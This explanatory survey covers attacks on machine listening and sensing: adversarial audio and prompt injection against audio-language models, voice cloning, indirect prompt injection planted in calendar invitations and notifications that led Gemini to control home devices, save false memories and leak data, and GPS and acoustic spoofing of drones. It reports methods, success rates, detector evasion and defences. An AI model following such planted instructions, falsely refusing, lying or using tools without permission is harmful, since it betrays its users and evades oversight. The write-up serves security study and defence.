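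Schönherr and colleagues knew the internals of their target, Kaldi, and Qin and colleagues knew those of theirs, a neural recogniser. *SoK* contacted the designers of each attack it surveyed. Both teams expected their sounds to fail from a distance or on another recogniser. Qin and colleagues had also optimised their sounds for simulated rooms, which may be why *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (Liu, Kapadia and Williamson, 2023) classes their attack as working through the air.

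Masking conflicts with room averaging because the added sound usually has to be louder to work when played in a room, but masking can hide extra loudness only where the recording is already loud.

### Why these attacks rarely work on another recogniser

Companies usually keep their voice assistants' models secret, so an attacker needs adversarial audio that transfers from another model. The *SoK* experiment that found almost no transfer used nine copies of DeepSpeech trained on the same data with different random starting values. The researchers altered 98 recordings so that a copy would transcribe them as any of 11 commands, producing 17,243 adversarial examples, some loud and some quiet. None worked on any other copy, and the target command did not appear among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts.

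Even starting every copy with identical values didn't help. The researchers attribute this to the graphics processors used for training, which introduce small random differences that make each copy respond slightly differently to unusual sounds.

Exact phrases are also harder to transfer to another model than image labels, because a speech recogniser must get every character of a command right, while an image classifier produces only one label. If each of 20 characters had an independent 90% chance of transferring, the whole phrase would transfer only 12% of the time.

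Attacks are more likely to transfer between related models. The CommanderSong recordings worked on iFLYTEK, a commercial Chinese recogniser, but failed on DeepSpeech. *SoK* suggests that iFLYTEK was probably a further-trained version of Kaldi, and further training may not change a model's responses much.

Devil's Whisper (2020) sent a commercial recogniser about 1,500 queries and used the transcripts to build a substitute model that imitated it and allowed gradients to be computed. The attack combined this substitute with a more capable open-source recogniser. According to *SoK*, it worked through the air on three commercial systems, from 5 centimetres to 2 metres away, and took about 4.6 hours to prepare. Keeping the models secret therefore did not fully protect these products, although an attacker had to prepare separately for each one.

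### Models that take audio without a transcript

Some newer assistants use an audio-language model instead of a separate speech recogniser. An encoder turns sound into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with any text. An attacker can therefore target the assistant's answer or action directly, without having to produce a false transcript.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*. In their scenario, the attacker alters a recording, such as a video or one participant's audio in an online meeting, and the victim then asks an assistant about it. The researchers computed the alteration to make the model's answer begin with words they chose, such as an agreement to run a web search. A language model generates each word from everything before it,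 including its own earlier words, so it tends to continue by carrying out the search. The attack is both an adversarial example and a prompt injection.

The attacker doesn't know what the victim will ask, so Chen and colleagues averaged over many sample requests, much as earlier attackers averaged over rooms. They also favoured alterations that made the model give the audio more attention, meaning more weight relative to the rest of its input. On one model, Voxtral-Mini, sounds computed for a single request worked 18 to 65% of the time with other requests, and averaging raised this above 77%.

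Across six kinds of misbehaviour, average success ranged from 79 to 96% on requests that had not been used to calculate the altered sounds. The sounds made models claim they couldn't hear, refuse ordinary requests, state falsehoods and pass on malicious links. Three models could also use software tools, and the sounds made them download files or email the user's calendar to the attacker. The calendar attack succeeded 95% of the time on one model but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending an email.

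SpeechGPT was the hardest model to attack, with success rates of 15 to 42% on the five kinds of misbehaviour that need no tools. It represents sound with 1,000 units, while the two similar models in the study use more than 16,300, so small changes to the audio have fewer ways to alter what its language model receives. The attack also worked less well in long recordings. With a 15-second alteration, success on one model fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one, but a 30-second alteration raised it to 89%.

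Chen and colleagues disguised the alteration as the natural echo of a room. Their evidence that people won't notice it is weak, because they relied on computed measures of sound quality and didn't run a listening test. They also compared each altered recording with a version that already had ordinary echo added, so the measures don't reflect the echo itself, which someone who knew the original might notice.

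### Transfer to commercial voice agents

The poor transfer between older recognisers offers less protection when a company publishes one version of its model and sells access to another. Chen and colleagues computed sounds on downloadable models and sent them to three commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI:

| What the sound made the agent do | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
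|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it couldn't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Use a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, the attackers had a downloadable version of the same model. They attacked Voxtral Small with sounds computed on Voxtral Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. The attacks succeeded less often against Voxtral Small, especially for the link, which has to be exact. The attackers sent only sounds that had already worked on the downloadable model, so an untested sound would succeed less often than these figures suggest.

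The results for Voxtral Small suggest that a shared encoder is enough for some transfer. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, targeted the encoder of Qwen2-Audio, a downloadable model. Without access to its language model, they computed a single addition to the audio that steered its answers across different recordings and speakers. One such addition might work against every product that uses the same public encoder, but this experiment covered only one model.

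Other attacks change what a model reports hearing. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) either asked misleading questions about sounds absent from the audio or inserted synthetic speech describing events that never happened. The combined success rate was 95.35% on Audio Flamingo 3 and 79.65% on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These figures don't separate the effect of the altered audio from that of the questions. Further training on 120,000 question-and-answer pairs cut the success rate by up to 49%.

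Chen and colleagues sent their sounds to the commercial agents as digital audio, so their results do not show that a loudspeaker could take over an assistant across a room. A real room would add its own echoes to the calculated ones and might spoil them. But an attacker doesn't have to play the sounds aloud if the assistant processes uploaded recordings, meeting audio or files it finds online.

### Disturbing or checking the sound

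Because adversarial sounds depend on exact values, a simple defence is to disturb all incoming audio slightly. Random noise too faint to affect normal transcription defeated Carlini and Wagner's quietest examples. Yuan and colleagues also reported success in preliminary tests with two ways of disturbing the audio. But an attacker who expects the disturbance can account for it when computing the sound, as Carlini and Wagner did with noise and MP3 compression, though the attack then has to be louder.

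Filtering works better against sounds that rely on masking. If people can't hear part of a recording, a recogniser can usually discard that part without losing any speech. Chen and colleagues left masking out of their comparison because earlier work had shown that simple filtering removes sounds hidden this way. An attacker could move the hidden sound into frequencies that the filter keeps, but people are more likely to hear it there.

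A device can also check whether a sound came from a person or a loudspeaker. *SoK* singles out a method by Blue and colleagues that worked at up to 5 metres and withstood an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Most other methods worked only at very short range or had no stated range, and many relied on learned models that an attacker could also deceive. These checks don't help an assistant that processes recordings, because its normal input comes from a loudspeaker or a file.

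Retraining a model on adversarial examples is a common defence for image models, but it has an extra weakness with audio because some noise-like commands produce almost the same features as real speech. The model then has little to tell them apart by. *SoK* argues that such training could make ordinary recognition worse without making the device safer.

### Detecting attacks on audio-language models

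Chen and colleagues tried several defences against their attack, but most helped little. Warning the model about hidden instructions lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check its own answer caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal recordings. This check almost always missed attacks that made the model falsely refuse a request or claim not to have heard it, because those answers look harmless.

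They also adapted WaveGuard, a detector that distorts a recording and checks how much the model's output changes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored below 0.6. The original WaveGuard compares transcripts, which these models don't produce, so the low score is weak evidence of how well it protects ordinary recognisers. Hiding part of the audio from the model scored higher, at 0.71 to 0.85. But at the setting where its two error rates were equal, this method still missed at least 21% of attacks and wrongly flagged at least 21% of harmless recordings.

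The best detector measured how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The team then designed an adaptive attack that drew less attention to the audio. The detector caught only 69% of these attacks, and their success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

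## Cloned voices and planted instructions in voice assistants

An attacker can try to control a voice assistant without hidden or distorted sounds, either by speaking in a copy of the owner's voice or by leaving written instructions in a message or calendar entry that the assistant later reads. To resist both attacks, the assistant has to work out who is speaking and whose instructions it should follow, and it can't determine either from an accurate transcript alone.

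### How a device checks a voice

Speech recognition tries to ignore the differences between voices, while speaker verification measures them. During set-up, the owner says a few phrases. A neural network that has learned to tell thousands of speakers apart turns each phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that depends mostly on the voice and little on the words. The device stores this vector. When someone speaks later, the network computes a new vector and the software compares the two:

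similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* is the stored vector and *b* the new one. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. The device accepts the speaker if the similarity reaches a set threshold.

The device can accept a stranger (false acceptance) or reject its owner (false rejection). Raising the threshold reduces false acceptance but increases false rejection. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Thresholds can't be compared directly across models. *De-AntiFake* (2025) used two verifiers with equal error rates of 1.8% and 1.6%, but one had a threshold of 0.25 and the other 0.697.

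Suppose the owner's similarity scores average 0.70, strangers' scores average 0.20 and a good clone's average 0.60. If each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Owner rejected | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 6.7% | 0.02% | 99.4% |
| 0.45 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 93.3% |
| 0.55 | 0.02% | 6.7% | 69.1% |
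| 0.65 | Below 0.001% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

A threshold of 0.45 separates the owner from strangers very well but accepts almost every cloned voice. A threshold strict enough to reject about two thirds of the clones would also reject the owner almost a third of the time.

### Cloned voices

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three freely available programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. They set the voice verifier's threshold to accept only 0.01% of ordinary impostors, but it accepted 43.1%, 56.2% and 82.7% of the clones from the three programs.

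The clones' average similarity to the real speakers ranged from 0.558 to 0.679, while two recordings of the same person typically score 0.6 to 0.8. The threshold was probably a little below 0.6, judging by these averages and the acceptance rates. A much higher threshold would have rejected some recordings of the real speakers.

The paper's abstract mentions commercial verifiers, but the results come from a verifier the team trained, so they don't give the acceptance rate for any particular product. The team also doesn't report how often this verifier rejected the real speakers. An attacker may need less speech than the team used, since some of the cloning systems listed in the paper need only 30 seconds to two minutes.

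A synthetic voice can match someone by accident if the software compares it with enough people. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) compared 60 voices that a program had generated from written descriptions with a large collection of voice actors. At the equal-error threshold, one model matched 11.7% of them to an actor and another matched 16.7%. Real recordings of people outside the collection also produced false matches, so the main cause was the number of similar voices in the collection. The effect still applies in a household, which has far fewer voices. If a stranger has a 1% chance of matching each stored voice, and the chances are independent, a device with five stored voices would accept that stranger 4.9% of the time.

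No invented voice matched an actor on both models, so requiring two models to agree would have prevented these accidental matches. That requirement might not stop a deliberate clone, which imitates the person whose voice the device has stored.

### Replayed and altered voices

An attacker can also play back a recording of the owner. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of speech privacy, note that the attacker can take the recording from social media or get the owner to say the right words in a spam call. The recording contains the owner's real voice, so its vector should match the stored one. The device would have to detect the loudspeaker or ask for a phrase that the attacker couldn't have recorded. A random phrase doesn't stop a cloning program, which can generate any phrase. Hong and colleagues tested only synthetic speech, so their error rates don't apply to replayed recordings.

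Adversarial examples work against speaker recognition too. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists a 2022 attack, computed on substitute models with simulated room echoes, that succeeded up to 98.5% of the time. In a 2023 attack, people spoke through plastic pipes that altered their voices, and the system identified them as a chosen target 60% of the time. Software that checks for signs of digital synthesis missed this attack because the voices were real.

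These attacks are unnecessary if the assistant never checks who is speaking. Elsayed notes in *Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (2026) that many assistants lack strong speaker verification, which leaves them open to simple recordings.

### Detecting synthetic speech

Because a good clone passes the similarity check, some systems add a detector that looks for traces of synthesis, such as unnatural jumps in the sound wave. The best detector that Hong and colleagues tested had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the three programs used to train it. The rate rose to 24.84% on speech from eight newer programs not used in training.

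At that setting, the detector would pass about 42 of the 169 synthetic recordings and flag about 39 of the 157 real ones. A household that gave 20 commands a day would have about five refused. The test was small, so the true rate could be several percentage points higher or lower, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. On two English collections from 2021, the same detector's error rates were only 3.48% and 4.59%, although it had been trained on Mandarin. Newer synthesis methods therefore seem to cause more errors than a change of language.

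Background noise also raised the error from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training on noisy recordings brought it down to 2.55%. Developers can simulate noise in advance, so it is easier to prepare for than a new cloning program. A voice check that unlocks a door or approves a payment needs a second form of proof, such as a PIN with a limit on wrong guesses.

### From malicious apps to planted text

Even a perfect voice check doesn't determine whose instructions an assistant should follow. In skill squatting, which researchers described in 2018, an attacker publishes a voice app (Amazon calls these skills) whose name sounds like that of a real one, such as "Cat Fax" for "Cat Facts". When the owner asks for the real skill, the assistant opens the attacker's instead. BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* recounts a related 2019 demonstration by the security firm SR Labs, which showed that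 a malicious skill could trick users into revealing their passwords.

Attackers can manipulate an assistant built on a language model without a malicious app, because the assistant also reads its owner's emails, calendar and messages. The model receives this material and the owner's request as one stretch of text, and nothing in the text reliably separates information from instructions. A stranger's calendar entry can therefore contain instructions that the assistant may follow. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive in material that the victim asks the assistant to read.

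Such text can reach household devices through Google's Gemini assistant, for example. A main language model plans each task and passes parts of it to smaller agents, which handle services such as Google Calendar and Google Home. Google let only the main model start an agent and kept each agent's working text private. But the main model still receives every agent's output, so any instruction in an event title returned by the calendar agent reaches the model that can start the home agent.

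### The Gemini calendar study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, planted instructions for Gemini in the titles of calendar invitations. When the victim asked Gemini about upcoming events and then thanked it for the answer, Gemini opened the apartment's windows, turned on the boiler or switched on the lights. A voice check wouldn't have stopped the attack, because the person speaking was the owner.

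The home devices responded through the Gemini mobile app. In other demonstrations, planted text made the assistant delete a calendar event, start a Zoom call that showed the victim on video, or send the victim's meeting titles to an outside server. Some of these attacks put the text in an email's subject line instead of an invitation.

The attacker needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Google Calendar can limit automatic additions to known senders, but that wouldn't stop a former partner or a colleague. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) adds that the planted text doesn't always take effect when the user asks about events. Nassi and colleagues tested only their own accounts and published videos of the results, not success rates over repeated trials, so their study shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work.

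### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a car industry standard for assessing hacking risks. They rated the impact of each attack by its worst effect on money, daily life, safety or privacy. They rated likelihood by averaging six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. A calendar attack needs a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine question from the victim (2). The average is 2.5, and anything above 2.4 counts as "very likely".

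They rated opening the windows as a critical risk because a burglar could climb in or someone could photograph the occupant. They rated the boiler and lights as high risks. They reported that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but their list has 10 of 14, or 71%.

They also estimated the risk with a full set of defences in place, assuming that an attacker would then need expert skills, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of work. This lowered the average score to 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely", and reduced the windows' risk from high to medium. One more point on any of the six scores would return it to high.

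### Google's fixes and the attacks that followed

The team reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published that June, lists five defences besides extra training of the model:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them.
- Reminders around the outside text tell the model to keep to the user's task.
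- Filters remove suspicious links and block external images.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm risky actions.
- Notices tell users when Google has stopped an attack.

Google said in response to the study that it had extended confirmations to device control and rerun the original attacks, with many variations, to check the fixes.

These defences stopped the known attack but not a new version of it. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes how Or Yair, one of the three researchers, planted text in phone notifications, which Gemini's voice assistant on Android can read aloud. The earlier method failed every time he tried it. He then found, by trial and error, a way to make users unknowingly approve actions, and Gemini again operated windows, a boiler and lights. The earlier risk estimate assumed an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the defences. Yair succeeded without it,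 although Google's defences weren't exactly the set in that estimate.

The new attack could also last longer, because it made Gemini save a false fact in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task to read the victim's recent messages. Even without controlling a device, an attacker could use planted text to make Gemini announce a fake message as if it came from one of the victim's real contacts. Voice makes such attacks harder to notice, because a driver who hears the assistant may never look at the screen.

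SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that better classifiers had fixed it. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the attack outside the research. Owners can also stop Gemini from reading their notifications.

TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* (2026) describes a later calendar attack, in which the security firm Miggo hid instructions in an event's description that made Gemini reveal private calendar entries and create deceptive events. According to Android Authority, the attack got past the changes Google made after the earlier study, and Google has since blocked it too.

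Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, accepts that Google can't solve this problem once and move on. Google now collects new attacks, generates variations of them and retrains its defences. Gavish reports that this has lowered the success rate of attacks but gives no figures.

Nassi and colleagues suggest that an assistant shouldn't start other agents after it has read outside material. This fixed rule could give home devices firmer protection because it doesn't depend on recognising malicious wording, but it would also block useful requests, such as turning on the heating if the calendar shows that the owner will be home early.

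### Smart speakers, Alexa+ and Siri

Morgan (2026), in *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live*, reported in July that Google was also bringing Gemini's conversational mode to first-generation Google Home speakers and displays. The attacks on home devices went through phones, and a speaker may have access to different tools. But Gemini's saved memory belongs to the user's account, so SafeBreach warns that a false fact planted through a phone could also affect a smart speaker.

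In March 2025, Amazon began rolling out Alexa+, an assistant built on a language model that can control a smart home. There seem to be no public tests of prompt injection against Alexa+, but that isn't evidence that it is safe. The Gemini results don't establish how exposed Siri is. Nassi and colleagues warn that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, summarises notifications as they arrive, so planted text could reach its language model before the owner asks for anything. They did not test this.

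## False position and motion readings in drones

A drone needs a state estimator to combine readings from several sensors, because no single sensor measures its position, speed and tilt quickly and accurately enough for flight. An attacker who falsifies one sensor's readings can push the drone off course or crash it. These attacks work just as well on a drone with no learned model, but they can also mislead learned models that depend on the readings. A planner takes the estimated position as given, and a tracker depends on a camera whose stabilising mount also reacts to false rotations. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used this effect on the mount to make a commercial drone follow the wrong target.

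### How a drone estimates its state

A drone's gyroscopes and accelerometers give about 200 readings a second. Adding up the readings gives tilt, speed and position, but it also adds up their errors. If a gyroscope is wrong by 0.1 degrees a second, the tilt estimate is wrong by 6 degrees after a minute. Satellite navigation updates only 5 to 10 times a second, but its errors don't accumulate. A compass supplies the heading.

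Some drones also have a downward camera, which helps where satellite signals are weak. Software measures how fast the ground appears to move, subtracts the part that comes from the drone's own rotation, and multiplies the rest by the height to get a speed. The rotation figure comes from a gyroscope, so a false gyroscope reading can corrupt this speed too. At a height of 10 metres, a false rotation of 3.4 degrees (0.06 radians) a second adds a false speed of 0.6 metres a second. An attacker can also change the camera's image, for instance by moving a pattern of light across the ground. In 2016, Davidson, Wu and colleagues argued in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* that anyone who knows how a navigation sensor's software works can control a drone by manipulating its surroundings.

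The usual state estimator is an extended Kalman filter. It predicts the drone's state from the IMU, then corrects the prediction whenever another sensor provides a measurement:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The difference in brackets is the residual. The weight *K* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement's estimated error is small compared with the prediction's. If the predicted position is 100 metres east of the starting point, the satellite reading is 104 metres and *K* is 0.25, the new estimate is 101 metres. A real filter corrects its estimates of position, speed, orientation and sensor errors together, so *K* is a matrix.

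A chain of controllers then uses the estimate to fly the drone. The first compares the estimated position with the intended one and chooses a tilt, the second converts the tilt into a rate of rotation, and the third sets the motors to produce that rotation. If a false satellite reading moves the estimate 5 metres east, the drone tilts and flies west.

Han and Kim (2026) point out in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion* that PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots, also send gyroscope readings straight to the controller that drives the motors. A false rotation reading therefore moves the drone before the estimator can correct it.

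### False satellite signals

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time of sending. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light, *c*, to get a distance:

*c* × (arrival time − sending time) = distance to satellite + *c* × clock error

The receiver has a cheap, imprecise clock, so it needs four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and the clock error. Light travels 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so tiny timing changes move the computed position a long way.

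Civilian GPS signals are weak and carry no proof of where they came from. A spoofer transmits stronger imitations, and once the receiver locks onto them, the attacker changes their timing or contents to choose the position the receiver computes. Jamming, which armies use alongside spoofing, only drowns out the real signals. *SoK*, a 2022 survey of sensor spoofing by Xu, Han and colleagues, describes a pen-sized transmitter costing $223 that researchers used against self-driving cars. Todd Humphreys and students at the University of Texas had already spoofed a drone's GPS at White Sands, New Mexico, in 2012. SecurityWeek reports that they took control of the hovering drone from about a kilometre away.

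If the false signals don't match the real ones at first, the receiver may lose its lock and then report a sudden jump in position, which can trigger the drone's emergency behaviour. A more careful attacker starts with signals that match the real ones, raises their power until the receiver follows them, and then changes them to shift the reported position.

### Making a drone drift and steering it

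Suppose a drone is hovering and false signals make it appear to be 5 metres east of its intended position. It flies west to correct the error. Because all the false signals come from one transmitter, the receiver computes the attacker's chosen position wherever the drone really is. After flying 5 metres west, the drone still appears to be 5 metres too far east, so it keeps flying west.

A false satellite position is enough to make a drone drift away. To steer it, the attacker has to watch where it goes and keep changing the false position so that the drone appears to respond to its own controls. The false movement must also roughly agree with the accelerometers. If they register a strong push to the west while the satellite position stays the same, the gap between the drone's predicted and measured positions grows, and the drone may reject the signal or land.

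Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, built a GPS signal generator that an operator can control live with a keyboard or joystick. They tested it over the air on popular DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber. The drones were vulnerable to spoofing, but taking complete control without crashing them required carefully adjusting the signals in real time. Steering a drone outdoors should be harder, because a chamber has no wind and keeps the drone close by.

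Those drones are now at least four years old, and Han and Kim regard satellite spoofing as easy for current drones to detect, because an abrupt change in position contradicts the inertial sensors. Their argument is weaker against an attacker who adjusts the signal continuously. Some attacks don't require steering the drone. The spoofing *SoK* describes one that forces a drone to land by making it compute a position inside a no-fly zone.

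### How sound becomes a false rotation

A drone's gyroscope is a chip containing a tiny mass that vibrates constantly in one direction. When the drone rotates, the Coriolis force pushes the mass sideways:

*F* = 2*m*Ω*v*

Here *m* is the mass, *v* is the speed of its vibration and Ω is the rate of rotation. The chip measures the sideways movement and calculates Ω from it.

Sound also pushes the mass, normally by a negligible amount. But a mass on springs has a natural frequency, and small pushes at that frequency build up into a large movement, as they do on a playground swing. This effect, called resonance, makes the chip output a rotation even though the drone is still.

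The mass resonates thousands of times a second, much too fast for a drone to follow. The false rotation becomes slow enough to matter when the electronics sample it at regular intervals, an effect called aliasing:

*f*_d = *f* − *n f*_s

When a vibration of frequency *f* is sampled *f*_s times a second, it appears in the readings at frequency *f*_d = *f* − *n f*_s, where *n* is the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. For a 20,003 Hz vibration sampled 1,000 times a second, *n* = 20 and *f*_d = 3 Hz. The vibration completes 20.003 cycles between samples. The 20 whole cycles bring the mass back to where it was, so at each sample it is only 0.003 of a cycle further on. Over 1,000 samples, this adds up to three cycles, so the readings look like those of a drone rocking back and forth three times a second.

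At exactly 20,000 Hz, every sample would fall at the same point in the mass's cycle, so the false rotation would be constant. A constant rotation would be more useful for steering but is hard to maintain, because *n* multiplies any error in the sampling clock. If the clock ran fast by one part in 10,000, the 20,003 Hz vibration would appear at 1 Hz instead of 3 Hz.

For a gyroscope, *f* is the frequency of the sound minus the frequency of the mass's own constant vibration. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) show in *Un-Rocking Drones* that the chip's circuit does this subtraction before the electronics sample the signal.

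### Tests on gyroscopes and accelerometers

Son, Shin and colleagues, in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), played pure tones to 15 gyroscope models from 10 centimetres away. Seven resonated, some at audible frequencies and others at ultrasonic ones. The fluctuation in their readings grew by up to 31 times. The other eight may have resonances the test missed, since the manufacturers' documents list resonant frequencies for five of them.

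The team then built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small speaker 10 centimetres above each sensor. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, as its motor commands swung between minimum and maximum. The other kept flying normally. Its gyroscope resonated only around the vertical axis, where the compass also measures the heading.

Nobody flew the longer range that the paper gives. Son and colleagues calculated it from the rate at which sound weakens with distance:

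level at *d* metres = level at 1 metre − 20 log₁₀ *d*

The drone crashed when exposed to sound at about 108.5 decibels. A directional loudspeaker that produces 140 decibels at 1 metre should reach that level at 37 metres, though this calculation leaves out wind, aim and the drone's movement.

Later gyroscopes had the same weakness. Jeong and colleagues found resonance in all six models they measured, including three that were not in the 2015 test, but all six came from one manufacturer.

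Son and colleagues could disrupt a sensor but not choose its output. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT* (2017), went further with accelerometers, which also contain a mass on springs. They tested 20 models from five manufacturers. In 15, the filter let some of the vibration through to the sampling stage, where aliasing turned it into a false, slowly fluctuating acceleration. In 13, the attackers could produce a steady false acceleration with a vibration strong enough to exceed the amplifier's range. The amplifier cut off the signal's peaks, and when it cut off more on one side than the other, the average was no longer zero. The filter then removed the fast vibration and passed on the average as acceleration.

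The team used a $5 speaker to add 3,000 false steps an hour to a Fitbit activity tracker. They also steered a toy car by playing a music file on the phone that controlled it. The car's app relied on the phone's accelerometer, so it was a much easier target than a drone whose estimator compares several sensors.

### Why the same sound crashes some drones and not others

Flight software has its own filters, and Jeong and colleagues found that these can be enough to keep a drone flying while its sensors resonate. In a simulation that ran entirely in software, the drone usually stayed in the air. A filter removed all signals above 30 Hz, and the drone's controls responded only to signals below about 5 Hz. But when the same flight software ran on a real circuit board connected to the simulation, the drone crashed every time.

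The difference was in the timing of the samples, which came exactly 4 milliseconds apart in the software simulation but at intervals that varied by about 0.46 milliseconds (one standard deviation) on the board. Irregular sampling measures a fast vibration at irregular points in its cycle, which spreads the false signal over many frequencies, including those below 5 Hz. A variation of 0.08 milliseconds was enough for an attack on the gyroscope to crash the drone, and 0.006 milliseconds was enough for an attack on the accelerometer. The sampling interval on a commercial drone, the 3DR Solo, varied by 0.10 milliseconds. When the team added simulated resonance to the Solo's readings as it hovered, it crashed only if the timing was irregular.

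### 103 possible routes

The spoofing *SoK* reviewed 71 papers on drones, self-driving cars and ground robots to find out how many such attacks are possible. It traced how data from six kinds of sensor pass through the software to the vehicle's movements, and found 103 routes that an attacker could use. Earlier researchers had demonstrated 26 of them, and nobody had tried the other 77.

Those 77 are predictions. The survey argues that known techniques would work for most of them. Its team built prototypes for the two remaining kinds, but tested them on recorded driving data and in a simulator.

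Several of these attacks act through learned models. False IMU readings can make a camera's stabiliser compensate for movement that isn't there, which blurs the image until an object detector misidentifies what it shows. A false position can make a self-driving car search the wrong part of the camera image for its traffic light. The survey excluded robots in which one network turns sensor data directly into movements, as not ready for commercial use, so its count doesn't cover VLA models.

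### Residual tests and the slow errors they miss

The state estimator's main protection is a residual test, which rejects a measurement that differs too much from the prediction. For example, if the estimator rejects any satellite position more than 10 metres from the one it predicted, it will immediately reject a false signal that makes the position jump by 50 metres.

Now suppose an attacker tracks the drone and adds an error that grows by half a metre a second. At five readings a second, that is 0.1 metres per reading. In a simplified filter that corrects only position, with *K* = 0.1, the residual *e* changes at each reading to

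(1 − *K*) × *e* + 0.1

The residual settles at 0.1/*K*, or 1 metre, well inside the limit. After ten minutes the position is wrong by about 300 metres, and no reading has failed the test. Accelerometers help little because they measure changes in speed, and this error grows at a steady rate. Adding up residuals over time can expose a small persistent error, but it also makes false alarms more likely.

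Slow gyroscope errors are even harder to detect, because most drones have no other kind of sensor that measures rotation rate directly. The estimator can infer the error only after the wrong tilt has moved the drone off its predicted path. Han and Kim simulated a false rotation of 3.4 degrees a second on a hovering drone. The controller rotated the drone the other way at the same rate to bring the reading back to zero, and after nine seconds the drone had tilted by 38 degrees. The estimator took 2.5 seconds to begin correcting the error, and the drone strayed 404 metres on average. An accelerometer error with the same initial effect moved the drone only 2.2 metres, because the estimator began correcting it after 0.14 seconds.

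Han and Kim then trained a program by trial and error to vary the false rotation according to the drone's visible movements. In 1,200 simulated attacks, it steered the drone from 220 metres away to within 10 metres of a chosen point 85.1% of the time. A simpler method that also used the drone's position succeeded in 20.8% of 24 attempts. PX4's own check for a faulty gyroscope never triggered. A separate detector, which compares the drone's commands with its movements, missed 16 of 21 successful attacks.

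The program also succeeded in all seven flights with real drones, from about 52 metres. But in these flights, software added the false readings over a radio link, and the program used the drone's own sensors instead of watching from outside. The flights therefore show what a precisely controlled false rotation can do, but not whether sound or a laser could produce one at a distance.

A residual test also works only while the estimator keeps running. *ConfuSense* (2025) describes an attack that changes a sensor's configuration instead of its readings. The attack can stall the Kalman filter and halt the control calculations, and doing so crashed the drone or sent it more than 30 metres off course.

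### Authenticated signals, spare sensors and damping

Authentication lets a receiver check that a satellite signal is genuine. Military GPS signals are encrypted, and GPS World describes them as incredibly difficult to spoof, but says an attacker might get around the encryption by jamming the signals if the drone then falls back on civilian ones. Europe's Galileo system now authenticates the messages in its civilian signals. This prevents an attacker from forging messages, but the attacker can still record real ones and rebroadcast them late, which changes the distances the receiver measures.

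Two satellite receivers some distance apart can reveal false signals from a single transmitter, because both compute the same false position. But this may not work on a small drone, where the distance between the receivers may be smaller than their normal position errors. A spare gyroscope helps most if it is a different model, since two of the same model resonate at nearly the same frequency. An attacker with enough equipment could still target both gyroscopes.

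Damping reduces the sound that reaches the sensor. Son and colleagues tried paper, acrylic, aluminium and foam, and all four performed about equally. About 24%, 16% and 60% of the sound's effect remained on the gyroscope's three axes. If the effect is proportional to sound pressure, that is a reduction of 4 to 16 decibels, far less than the 120 decibels that Son and colleagues cite from earlier work for an inch of foam. Enclosing the sensor can also make it overheat.

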